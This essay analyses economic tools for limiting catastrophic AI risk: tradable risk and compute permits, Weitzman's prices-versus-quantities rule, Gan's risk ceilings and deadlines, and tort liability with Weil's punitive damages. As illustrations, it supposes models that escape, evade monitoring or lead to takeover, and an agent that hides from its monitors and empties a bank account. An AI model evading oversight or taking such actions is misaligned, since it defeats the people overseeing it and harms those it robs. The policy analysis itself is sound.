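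Measuring permits by the negative logarithm of the chance of survival would solve this. Each shot would require permits for 0.18 and seven shots would require permits for 1.28, however the player bundled them. Up to about 1,000 risk units, the two measures are practically the same.

Whatever unit is used, adding up companies' risks can give the wrong total if those risks are not independent. If A and B each hold 5 units but use the same monitoring software, and it fails for both in the same circumstances, their combined risk may be little more than 5 units. The sum can also be too low. Suppose A's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping in a given year but can do no serious harm unless one of B's models helps it, which has another 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Together they create one risk unit that assessors will miss if they examine each company alone.

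Many people would also object to the permit itself. *Risk Contracts* accepts that someone could run an experiment that might destroy the world, provided they had bought enough of the risk budget. Any risk budget above zero gives somebody that permission, and quotas give it for free. The paper favours an explicit calculation over a taboo on discussing any risk of extinction. Still, a developer might argue in court that its permits made its conduct lawful, so the law would have to state that holding a permit is no defence against a claim for harm.

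### When the assessors change their minds

A new research finding can triple a developer's estimated risk, whereas it wouldn't change how much carbon dioxide a steelworks emits. Suppose B holds 8 permits for its 8 units of risk, all from the four-step pathway to loss of control, and assessors learn in June that its models evade monitoring one time in three instead of one in ten. B's estimated risk rises to nearly 27 units, so it needs about 19 more permits. The only other holder, A, has 2 permits and is using both, so B couldn't buy enough at any price.

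The regulator could freeze each assessment for the year, but B would then stay within the law even though total world risk was about 29 units under a cap of 10. If the regulator instead demanded immediate compliance, B would have to suspend most of its work, including products its customers depend on. The regulator could also sell emergency permits, but that would raise the cap. As a tolerable compromise, it might let small revisions wait until the following year and treat large ones as grounds for stopping the work.

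Estimates can also fall. If the assessors halved theirs, they would count 5 units of risk each for A and B, even if neither took any precautions. The 10 permits would cover all of it, so their price would drop to zero. Society would meet its risk budget at no cost if the new estimates were right, but the market would give developers no incentive to leave a margin for error in case the estimates were too low.

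Permit prices in the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, crashed because the authorities issued too many permits. They later tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that emissions under the scheme have since fallen by roughly 47 percent, though that figure doesn't separate the effect of the permits from other causes. The EU could recognize its mistake because it knew how much its factories emitted. A regulator of AI risk couldn't tell from a low price whether it had issued too many permits, underestimated the risk, or both.

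A few years of a loose cap would also be more dangerous for AI than they were for Europe's emissions, because later cuts could make up for some of the extra emissions but not for a catastrophe. A government would therefore do better to start with a tight cap and state in the law that it may cancel permits without compensation. Otherwise, developers that had paid $3.2bn for each permit would fight every reduction, and their saved permits would keep the market oversupplied for years.

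### A handful of buyers

With so few developers, one could use permits to keep competitors out. Suppose a newcomer, C, offers A $10bn for 2 permits. A could free them by spending another $7.2bn on precautions, so it would normally accept. But if competition from C would reduce A's profits by $20bn, A will refuse, and C cannot enter the market even if it is the safest developer of the three. A might also buy permits it doesn't need and leave them unused, which would at least lower the total risk.

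The regulator could limit how many permits one company may hold, make unused permits expire, or reserve some for newcomers. Bornstein and Bedi suggest that a government could use the assistance factor to give fewer free permits to companies that behave like monopolists. That works only for permits the government gives away. A reserve for newcomers would also work under an auction, but the regulator would have to take the reserved permits out of the existing cap.

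### Caps on compute, power and robots

Most later proposals cap something that inspectors can count, which avoids the problem of measuring risk. One is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario describing what the group thinks the United States and China should do about AI.

| Proposal | What a permit covers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *Risk Contracts* | A probability of destroying the world | To keep extinction risk within a budget |
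| Christoph | Compute for high-stakes training, adjusted for assessed risk | To reward safeguards |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Electrical power for running models | To save energy and help smaller companies |
| AI Futures Project | New robots and computing hardware | To limit growth |

Outsiders can verify compute, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Christoph tries to correct for this with a multiplier based on independent evaluations. If A's multiplier were 0.5 and B's were 2, 100 permits would let A use 200 units of compute or B use 50. The scheme would therefore cap compute multiplied by assessed risk, and total compute would depend on who bought the permits.

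The scheme depends on the multiplier, but Christoph leaves open how to calculate it. If it matched each developer's actual risk per unit of compute, his permits would in effect be risk permits and would need the same assessors. If it ranged only from 0.5 to 2 while actual risk varied a thousandfold, it would correct for very little of the difference. He compares it to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets, which involve a similar trade-off between what regulators can measure and what banks can game. He also expects developers to split their training runs to stay below the threshold. The auction revenue would pay for auditors and safety testing in countries that lack them.

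Bornstein and Bedi want to save energy and make AI research affordable for universities and small companies. Their permits cover the power that companies use to run models for customers. They exempt training, because they fear that a general cap would harm research, and so they leave out much of the activity that could lead to a catastrophe. Their model is still useful for the choice between free permits and an auction. A company weighs better performance against the cost of computing, and chooses

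compute used = (*k* ÷ (*a* + *b*))<sup>1/(*k* + 1)</sup>

where *a* is the running cost of a unit of compute, *b* is the permit price, and *k* describes how quickly performance improves with more compute. If *k* is 1 and a permit costs three times as much as the computing, the company uses half as much compute as it would without the scheme. The number of free permits it received doesn't appear in the formula. A free permit discourages use as much as a purchased one, because a company that uses it gives up the chance to sell it.

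That holds only if the company cannot earn more free permits by using more compute, but Bornstein and Bedi would base each company's allocation on its computing output. A company exactly as efficient as the benchmark would eventually get back a permit for each one it used, so the price would hardly restrain it. The scheme would still reward companies for using less power per calculation, as intended, but it would not reliably limit the total. A risk scheme that allocated permits this way would have the same flaw.

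### Limiting growth in *AI 2040*

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. They ban the most dangerous research, monitor each other's data centres, and pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. Cap-and-trade is meant to keep their economies from growing too far apart. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese by 100 percent, the American economy would be nine times the size of the Chinese one after ten years, and the imbalance could start another arms race. The scenario therefore confines AI-driven industry to monitored zones and limits how fast it can expand.

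In a scenario written by Daniel Kokotajlo's team, countries limit growth in their production of robots and computing hardware to fourfold a year, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describe the limit as one doubling of growth a year. The review gives the American cap for 2032 as 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips, with a permit for one robot costing about $200,000. Citizens receive the proceeds of the permit auctions, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. Selling 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for every American today. *Plan A by AI 2040* mentions a dividend of $45,000 in 2032.

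These permits put no price on catastrophe. A robot permit costs the same whether the model controlling the robot was carefully tested or recklessly built. The scenario relies on its other rules for safety, and even with all of them, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent, or 150,000 risk units. The caps could still reduce the danger indirectly, by keeping the agreement stable and by limiting the hardware available if it breaks down. For the same reason, the plan includes the option of requiring permits for consumer chips if their production looks likely to reach about twice its current level, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports. The alternative is to redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

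The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the agreement to negotiate. Allocating permits by population would reduce China's lead in robots, while allocating them by existing stock would preserve that lead, which the United States would oppose. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. Within the United States, Democrats might demand a strict cap to protect jobs and Republicans a loose one to create wealth. The reviewer would leave robots out of the main agreement for a year or two. A treaty on risk permits would face the same dispute over shares, and risk is much harder to measure than the number of robots.

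Séb Krier, a critic who works at an AI company, objects to the power such caps give to governments. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his complaint about "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning the value that permits have only because the state limits their number. In the example of A and B, those rents are the $32bn a year that 10 permits would fetch. An auction gives this money to the public and free allocation gives it to the developers, but officials decide how much there is in both cases. In the discussion below the response, one of the scenario's writers defends cap-and-trade as the most libertarian way to regulate, because companies decide who uses the permits. That is a fair answer to the charge of central planning, but it leaves open how to stop officials from misusing the cap.

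The same writer concedes that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to arrange this way. Regulators can't count ideas or require a company to surrender them at the end of the year. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement fears that researchers will find an algorithm that can run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make a cap on large computers useless. *AI 2040* tries to slow such research by other means. Another commenter, who worked on the project, would instead let algorithms improve and restrict the supply of compute much more severely, which he thinks could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases.

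## Choosing between a fixed price and a fixed quantity of risk

A charge of $3.2bn a unit and a supply of 10 permits led developers A and B to make the same cuts at the same cost. The results matched because the regulator in the example had the right cost figures. When the regulator is wrong about costs, total risk under a charge can end up higher or lower than planned, while a fixed supply of permits holds total risk steady and the permit price changes instead.

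Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) worked out whether setting the wrong price or the wrong quantity does more harm. Weitzman thought that his fellow economists tended to prefer prices and most other people quantities, and that neither side had a general reason. He rejected the common claim that a price requires less information, since a regulator needs the same knowledge of costs and benefits to set either one correctly. He also pointed out that large companies almost never use internal prices to run their divisions. Ford and General Motors had tried it in a few limited experiments and gone back to planning.

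### Weitzman's formula

The formula uses three numbers. The slope of the marginal cost of risk reduction, *c*, is how much more each further cut costs than the one before. The slope of marginal damage, *b*, is how much more harm each further unit of risk does than the one before. The variance of the cost shock, *s2*, is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of marginal cost. The expected advantage of a charge over a cap, in money, is

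advantage of a charge = *s2* × (*c* − *b*) ÷ (2*c*<sup>2</sup>)

If the result is negative, the cap is better, and this happens whenever *b* is larger than *c*. The formula assumes that both marginal lines are roughly straight near the planned level, and that the regulator cannot change its choice for a while after the true costs emerge.

If the price rises by $1bn, A cuts another 2.5 units and B another 0.625, or 3.125 in total. One more unit of cuts from the pair therefore raises their marginal cost by $1bn ÷ 3.125, or $0.32bn, so *c* is 0.32. Suppose that their marginal cost is equally likely to be $1.6bn higher or $1.6bn lower than the regulator expected. Then *s2* is 1.6 squared, or 2.56. The regulator aims to cut 10 of the 20 units, where it expects marginal cost and marginal damage both to be $3.2bn.

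| | Costs turn out high | Costs turn out low |
|---|---|---|
| Risk left under 10 permits | 10 units | 10 units |
| Permit price | $4.8bn | $1.6bn |
| Risk left under a $3.2bn charge | 15 units | 5 units |

(In the low-cost case A gets rid of all its 10 units and B cuts 5, which assumes that most of the saving falls to B.)

If every unit of risk does the same damage, *b* is zero and the charge is better by $4bn (2.56 × 0.32 ÷ 0.2048). If *b* is 0.64, the cap is better by the same amount.

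In the first result, the charge comes out $4bn ahead of the cap whether costs are high or low. When costs are high, the cap forces developers to make five cuts they would skip under the charge. Those cuts cost between $3.2bn and $4.8bn each, $4bn on average, and each prevents $3.2bn of damage, so the cap wastes five times $0.8bn, or $4bn. When costs are low, developers make five more cuts under the charge than under the cap. These cost $2.4bn on average and prevent $3.2bn of damage each, a gain of $4bn. With *b* at 0.64, damage per unit climbs from $3.2bn to $6.4bn as risk rises from 10 units to 15. The five cuts that developers skip under the charge when costs are high would then have prevented $4.8bn of damage each on average, at an average cost of $4bn, so skipping them loses $4bn in total.

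With these costs, a charge can beat a cap by at most $4bn unless marginal damage falls as risk rises, but the cap's advantage has no upper limit. If *b* were 3.2, the cap would be better by $36bn. Nearly flat marginal costs can also make the cap's advantage larger. If *c* were half as large, the same shock would move total risk by 10 units instead of 5, and with *b* at 0.64 the cap's advantage would grow from $4bn to $24bn. Weitzman concluded that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can, and that planners unsure of the slopes will often prefer the more conservative instrument.

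Uncertainty about the damage does not appear in the formula. Adar and Griffin (1976), in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*, likewise found that taxes, standards and auctioned pollution rights do equally well on average if the regulator is unsure only about damage. The wide disagreement over how likely and how damaging an AI catastrophe would be therefore doesn't, by itself, favour either a charge or a cap.

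### More than one developer

A charge looks better relative to fixed quotas when many producers face separate shocks, because it leads producers with lower reduction costs to reduce more. Suppose three similar developers together have the same cost slope as A and B, and *b* is 0.64. If one shock of $1.6bn hits all three, a charge does $4bn worse than fixed quotas. If each developer faces its own independent shock of that size, the charge does $1.3bn better.

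Much of that gain comes from letting cuts move between companies, which permits also allow. The charge in this example is still $1.3bn worse than tradable permits. Weitzman thought it was better in theory to set the total by command and let a market divide it. He also expected producers with similar technology to have similar shocks. Frontier developers use much the same chips and methods, so a discovery that makes safety harder for one will probably make it harder for the others.

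According to *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the things traded are not close substitutes, even if the regulator sets an exchange rate between them. Correctly measured units of risk are good substitutes for each other, but units of compute are not when one company is careful and another is reckless.

### How steep the damage is

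Weitzman's examples come from pollution and planning, so applying his rule to AI is an inference. How the rule applies depends largely on what the regulator prices or caps.

If risk is measured as the probability of a catastrophe with a fixed loss, expected damage rises in nearly a straight line. Going from 14 risk units to 15 adds the same expected loss as going from 4 to 5, so *b* is close to zero and a charge looks better. Carbon dioxide is similar, because one year's emissions are a tiny part of the stock already in the air and each tonne does about the same damage. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) reports that economists who apply Weitzman's rule to climate change mostly favour a tax. The line bends at very high levels of risk. Another company's contribution matters less if catastrophe is already likely, but people also demand steeply rising compensation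 for large risks of death. The argument also assumes a finite loss, which Weitzman's separate theorem on unbounded losses calls into question.

A fixed quantity may suit compute and capability better than a price, because danger may jump when models pass some threshold. Weitzman's examples of thresholds include a river that slightly more pollution would make unfit for swimming, and a defence just strong enough to neutralise an attack. Safeguards that barely contain a model are like that defence, since they would lose most of their value if they were slightly weaker. In an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft, he would order the flights, even if that were somewhat wasteful, because offering a price might bring too few.

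A threshold is a reason to prefer a cap only if regulators know roughly where it is. Suppose they are sure that it lies between 100 and 110 units of compute, so that each unit above 100 adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. A charge that let the total drift from 99 to 105 would create a 50 percent chance of disaster, so a cap at 100 is clearly better. Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200. Each unit then adds half a percentage point of risk whatever the current total, so expected damage again rises in a straight line with compute, and a charge is better under the formula. At $3.4bn per risk unit, though, that charge would be $17 trillion for each unit of compute, which would stop the industry just as a ban would.

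The simplest reason to choose a cap is a firm social limit on risk. If the public will tolerate no more than 10 units, a $3.2bn charge lets risk exceed that limit by 50 percent whenever costs turn out high. An economist could ask why the eleventh unit is so much worse than the tenth. A government that has promised a limit can answer that people agreed to a maximum rather than an average.

Weitzman also mentions that prices are hard to apply in practice because a charge requires a measured amount. It is hard to measure how much pollution seeps out of an open-pit mine, but easy to check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, inspectors can more easily check whether an AI company's monitoring is running than estimate how many risk units it removes. The AI Futures Project names taxes and subsidies among the possible ways to pace AI, but its four main options are all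 limits of some kind.

Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that when several governments regulate a shared harm, each should still follow the original rule and compare the slopes of its own costs and benefits, provided that the uncertainties in different jurisdictions are independent. The United States and China could therefore both be acting sensibly if one chose a charge and the other a cap.

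### When costs and danger rise together

The basic formula assumes that shocks to cost are unrelated to shocks to damage. If the two tend to rise together, a charge does worse, because developers cut back on precautions when precautions matter most. Weitzman adjusts the formula by subtracting the covariance of the two shocks (a measure of how far they move together) divided by *c*. *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (Stavins, 1996) examines such cases.

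Suppose *b* is zero, but the damage per unit is $0.8bn higher when costs are $1.6bn higher, and $0.8bn lower when costs are $1.6bn lower. The covariance is 1.28, and dividing it by 0.32 gives $4bn, which cancels the charge's advantage. If the damage shock were as large as the cost shock, the cap would be better by $4bn. If costs and damage moved in opposite directions, the charge's advantage would grow by $4bn with the smaller damage shock and by $8bn with the larger one.

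The cost of giving up compute and the harm from using it probably rise together. A better algorithm makes each chip more valuable to the developer, and it also makes the model trained on that chip more capable and perhaps more dangerous. This is a further reason to cap compute instead of taxing it. The problem is smaller if the government charges for risk itself, because a discovery that makes safety harder raises the cost of removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction but not the expected harm from that chance.

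### Changing the charge

The law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell defend taxes by arguing that Weitzman's result holds only if the government must use a single fixed tax rate. If damage rises steeply, the government can make the rate rise with it. It can also change the rate when it learns that the old one was wrong. Weitzman had already conceded in 1974 that in theory a regulator need not choose a single price or a single quantity. He compared only those two options because they are simple and governments use them.

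In the example with *b* at 0.64, the government could announce a charge of $3.2bn per unit if 10 units remain, rising or falling by $0.64bn for each unit above or below that. When costs are high, the developers cut 8.3 units and pay about $4.3bn for each of the 11.7 that remain. When costs are low, they cut 11.7 units and the charge falls to about $2.1bn per unit. In both cases marginal cost equals marginal damage, and the schedule beats the cap by $1.3bn and the flat charge by $5.3bn.

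Such a schedule is harder to run with several companies, because each company's rate depends on how much risk the others create, so each would have to guess the others' plans before deciding on its own. The regulator could instead watch the total risk and revise a common rate. Weitzman agreed that the choice between prices and quantities would no longer matter if the regulator could do this continually and developers responded at once. During a takeoff, the regulator might not have time to revise the rate. In one scenario, described below, half of the gain in capability comes in the last 3 of 18 months, so a legislature that set the rate once a year would miss most of it.

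Regulators can revise caps too. In *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, Pizer and Prest consider permits that companies can carry from one period to the next. Today's permit price then depends on the price companies expect later, and a government that understands this can update the cap repeatedly to reach the best outcome in every period. Under those assumptions, prices are never better than caps. Weitzman objects that companies and governments would have to form correct expectations about each other, which is difficult for real people.

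In his own model, the regulator fixes the rules for two periods and companies can move permits freely between the periods. Permits that can be saved and borrowed then always rank between a fixed charge and a fixed cap. If A and B face independent shocks of $1.6bn in each of two years and *b* is 0.64, fixed yearly caps beat bankable permits by $4bn and a charge by $8bn. If *b* is zero, the order reverses and the gaps stay the same. Banking lowers costs by letting developers cut risk in the cheaper year, but it makes the amount of risk vary more from year to year.

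A government can also adjust a cap by tying it to an index. In *Indexed regulation*, Newell and Pizer compare a fixed cap on carbon emissions with one that follows GDP, and find that neither is better in every country. A compute cap could be tied to algorithmic efficiency in the same way. At the rate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, the number of permits would have to halve every nine months to keep capability under the same limit.

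### Price ceilings and floors

A government can also combine a cap with a price. It issues a fixed number of permits, promises to sell more if the price reaches a ceiling, and buys permits back if the price falls to a floor. A pure charge and a pure cap are special cases of this combination, so the best combination is at least as good as either. Weitzman traces this insight to a 1976 paper by Marc Roberts and Michael Spence. William Pizer later found that adding only a ceiling, often called a safety valve, can substantially lower the expected cost of a cap-and-trade system.

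Suppose A and B have 10 permits with a ceiling of $4bn and a floor of $2.4bn, and *b* is 0.64.

| | Risk left if costs are high | Risk left if costs are low | Average gain over the plain cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cap | 10 units | 10 units | 0 |
| Flat $3.2bn charge | 15 units | 5 units | −$4bn |
| Cap with ceiling and floor | 12.5 units | 7.5 units | $1bn |

When costs are high, the government sells 2.5 extra permits. The developers avoid cuts that would have cost $4.4bn a unit, and society bears extra damage of $4bn a unit. When costs are low, the government buys back 2.5 permits, and the developers make cuts that cost less than the damage they prevent.

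However, if safety turns out to be harder than everyone hoped, the price ceiling allows 12.5 units of risk instead of the agreed 10. If alignment (making an AI's goals match what its developers intend) proves very difficult, permit prices will soar, and the ceiling will then allow the most risk.

A reserve inside the budget gives some of the same relief. The government could issue 8 permits at first and hold back 2, to be sold at $4.8bn each. In the high-cost case developers would buy both, bringing total risk to its limit of 10 units. The price could then rise without limit, so the reserve protects developers only from moderate cost surprises.

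A price floor is easier to defend. When assessors halved their estimates in the earlier example, permits became worthless and developers lost any reason to reduce risk further. If the government had promised to buy permits at $2.4bn, developers would have kept making every risk reduction that cost less than that. Buying back permits can only lower total risk, so a floor never conflicts with the risk budget, but taxpayers have to fund it.

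### A ceiling on danger and a deadline on delay

A cap fixes the level of risk but leaves the burden of compliance uncertain, and in a race the most important burden may be delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a government that promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a year late, since a longer delay would let a foreign rival overtake it.

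Gan contrasts the ceiling with rules that fix how a company divides its compute. The AI Futures Project, for instance, suggests reserving 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. A ceiling fixes the danger and lets the dates slip, while a fixed division of compute does the reverse. Gan compares this to Weitzman's choice between fixing a price and fixing a quantity, although none of Gan's rules sets a price.

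In the model, a developer at full speed spends half of its compute on making models more capable, 5 percent on safety research and the rest on serving customers. Its compute doubles every six months. Safety research produces knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous, but nobody knows how productive that research is. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's estimates of an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent risk, which falls to 40 percent under regulation. He adds his own assumption that the regulation amounts to a 12-month pause, and derives a central value of 8.3 percent for the share of all later danger that a month of safety research at the usual rate removes. His ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies.

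The two promises can conflict. Without any safety research, the most capable model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so its danger has to halve almost six times. Even with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the central value for research productivity, and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months. The deadline allows the takeoff to last 30 months, 12 more than the usual 18. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the central value, the reduction takes more than 30 months, and no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

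Under Gan's main strategy, the developer spends all its compute on safety for a year and then follows its original development schedule. Because it then has four times as much compute at each stage, development needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent, and safety research gets the rest. The developer keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the central value. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. At the central value, it is 2 percent.

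Under these promises, customers get no AI services until month 30, so they lose all of the services' value over the first two years and 13 percent of it over five years. Better knowledge of how well safety research works would greatly reduce these losses. If regulators could rule out the possibility that safety research is less productive than the central value, the developer would need only 7.5 months of safety work at the start. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent.

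When safety research is less productive than expected, the two kinds of rule fail in the ways Weitzman's comparison suggests. Gan simulates a developer that slows down just enough to stay under the risk ceiling. It falls 12 months behind in the central case, 25 months if safety research is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive, which is far beyond the deadline. Fixed compute shares would keep the developer on schedule, but if safety research achieved nothing, they would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the slowdown would only make the world spend more time with dangerous models.

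The ceiling alone still allows a high total chance of catastrophe. If the danger stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, that chance would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's strategy carries much less risk because the danger reaches the ceiling only at the very end. He notes that a limit on cumulative danger would bound the total directly, and a government with a risk budget would need that kind of limit.

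The 8 percent depends on several judgments, and Gan says his numbers are not estimates. The productivity thresholds are the same whether the full-speed risk starts at 25, 10 or 5 percent, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. Other assumptions matter more. The model assumes that developers obey, that assessors can measure the danger each month, that the danger ends when the takeoff does, and that lessons from early models fully protect later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as models advanced, the main strategy would need safety research to be more productive than the central value.

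Compute also doubles every six months regardless of what the developer does. In the 8 percent case, the company serves no customers for two and a half years while its computing power grows 32-fold, so someone else would need to pay for that growth. Gan's service cost includes only what customers lose, so it doesn't account for how the company would pay its bills. A government that wanted this result would probably have to finance the research itself or let developers keep some customers, and the second option would leave less compute for safety.

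## Liability as a price paid after harm

Unlike charges and permits, liability needs no official estimate of the risk before anything goes wrong, because the prospect of being sued for damages already works as a price. A developer with a 1 percent chance of having to pay $1bn faces an average cost of $10m, so it should be willing to spend up to $10m to remove that chance.

American lawyers call this field tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than broken contracts, from car accidents to medical malpractice. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised privately hired verifiers, thinks its main advantage is that the government doesn't need to know how to make AI safe. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he says that nobody can yet specify the steps that would make an AI system safe, so the law should leave developers, who employ most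 of the experts, to work them out. For example, a developer that was unsure about a model might decide to wait six months for better safety tools, which no regulator would have thought to require.

### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, whereas under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the court considers reasonable. American courts decide most accident cases by negligence, but Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers as examples of activities subject to strict liability.

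Suppose each unit of developer A's risk causes $3.2bn of expected harm a year, and A could pay for all of it. Under strict liability, A would behave as it did under the charge. It would spend $12.8bn to cut 8 of its 10 units and expect to pay $6.4bn a year in damages for the other 2. Under negligence, if the court considered cutting 8 units reasonable, A would make the same cuts but owe nothing for the remaining 2, and the victims would bear that harm.

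The liability rule affects whether A stays in business. If A earns $15bn a year before these costs, it makes a profit of $2.2bn under negligence but a loss of $4.2bn under strict liability, so it would close under strict liability. That is the right result if A's earnings reflect the full value of the business. But if other people gain a further $10bn that A cannot charge them for, the business is worth $25bn and costs $19.2bn, and closing it would be a mistake.

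Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence to strict liability mainly because of those uncharged benefits. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has answered that the government should keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that the government could target the subsidies precisely enough. Even a heavily subsidised developer would have a reason to stop its model from writing code that is useful to most people but dangerous in the hands of a few.

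Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about what negligence covers. Weil argues that a court can find a developer negligent only for omitting a specific precaution, so negligence doesn't cover harm from a model that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as negligent if the remaining risk was unreasonably large. Judges tolerate a truck driver who takes a longer route for the scenery, even though this endangers more pedestrians, because social norms allow it, but no such norm protects a company that releases a model it cannot control.

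Weil would extend the rule for dynamite, which lawyers call the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, to advanced AI. Ramakrishnan sees legal obstacles. The most recent restatement of American tort law, an influential summary for judges, excludes activities in common use, and more companies are learning to build dangerous models. Courts have also generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them.

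### When liability works better than regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between making people pay for harm and telling them in advance how to behave: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

For catastrophic AI risk, liability's only clear advantage over regulation is that it relies on the judgment of developers, who know far more about their models than any agency does. That advantage is limited when the developers themselves don't know how to make the models safe. Liability is also usually cheaper to run, since courts act only when harm occurs while inspectors must check everyone, but the saving is small with four or five frontier developers. Two other considerations favour regulation: no developer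 could pay for a true catastrophe, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

In Shavell's (1984) *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk as much as it should. Regulation falls short because the regulator knows too little, and liability falls short because firms expect to escape some lawsuits or be unable to pay the damages. Using both is generally better than using either alone. Weil and Ramakrishnan accept the combination but disagree about which instrument to rely on more. Ramakrishnan and two co-authors described tort law as mostly a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, objects that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers impose risks on other people.

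### Harm beyond what a developer owns

A 0.1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion of harm has an expected cost of $10bn. A developer worth $500bn can lose no more than $500bn, so its own expected loss is $0.5bn. It would turn down a $1bn precaution that removed the whole risk, even though the precaution would prevent $10bn of expected harm.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, found that this gap distorts two decisions. A firm may take up an activity it should avoid. For example, a utility with $100m in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm. The firm may also take too little care in running the plant. The gap widens with the size of the disaster. At $10m a life, the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, about 6,800 times the assets of the $500bn developer. Liability would charge that developer $0.5m for a risk unit,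 compared with $3.4bn under the risk charge.

Shavell found that negligence works somewhat better than strict liability here, because a firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing, while under strict liability care only makes payment less likely. Ramakrishnan applies this to AI with a hypothetical developer that owns $5bn, could cause $200bn of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns below add the expected harm, first in full and then only up to the $5bn the developer could lose.

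| Safety programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Total cost to developer, strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

Society would do best with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the developer buys the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive programmes. On these figures, this is true only of the advanced one. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer pays $50m for it and owes no damages, which is cheaper than the $60m total for the basic one. If courts require the comprehensive programme, which costs $200m, the developer would still choose the basic one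 at $60m. The comprehensive programme would be cheaper for the developer only if it had assets of more than $30bn, compared with $37.5bn under strict liability.

Even this modest advantage is disputed. Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when precautions cost money, as most AI precautions do, strict liability produces more care than negligence.

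Ramakrishnan adds that after a disaster, a developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may gamble on a risky new model that could earn enough to save it. A company close to building superhuman AI would be gambling for an unusually large prize. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) explains that requiring firms to hold more assets or insurance can narrow the gap between the harm they cause and what they can pay. However, no insurer could cover the largest harms.

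### Weil's punitive damages

Since nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would collect them earlier. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have gone much further, the court would add punitive damages, which are payments on top of the victim's compensation. They would cover the expected harm from disasters for which no court could ever award compensation. In its simplest form the calculation is:

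punitive award = uncompensable expected harm ÷ chance of a related compensable case

Suppose a developer's models create one risk unit, meaning $3.4bn in expected harm that cannot be compensated. If the models have a 1 percent chance of causing a related accident small enough for a court to handle, the court must award $340bn when one happens. The developer's expected payment before any accident is then 1 percent of $340bn, or $3.4bn, the same as it would owe under the risk charge.

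Weil also counts disasters short of extinction. In the interview, he imagines a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. At $10m a life, the first risk adds $1bn to the $3.4bn for the second. The threshold above which harm counts as uncompensable depends on how much insurance developers can buy. Weil's paper set it at $1 trillion, but he says existing policies only cover up to around $10bn, so courts should start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that proves it can buy more cover.

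Weil also wants courts setting punitive damages to give heavy weight to how closely the accident is related to the catastrophic risk. Otherwise developers would work on preventing the accidents that lead to lawsuits and neglect that risk. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, correcting the advice will do little to prevent an AI takeover, so the punitive award should be small or zero. If an agent hides from its monitors and empties a bank account, better monitoring would reduce the risk of both theft and takeover, so the award should be large.

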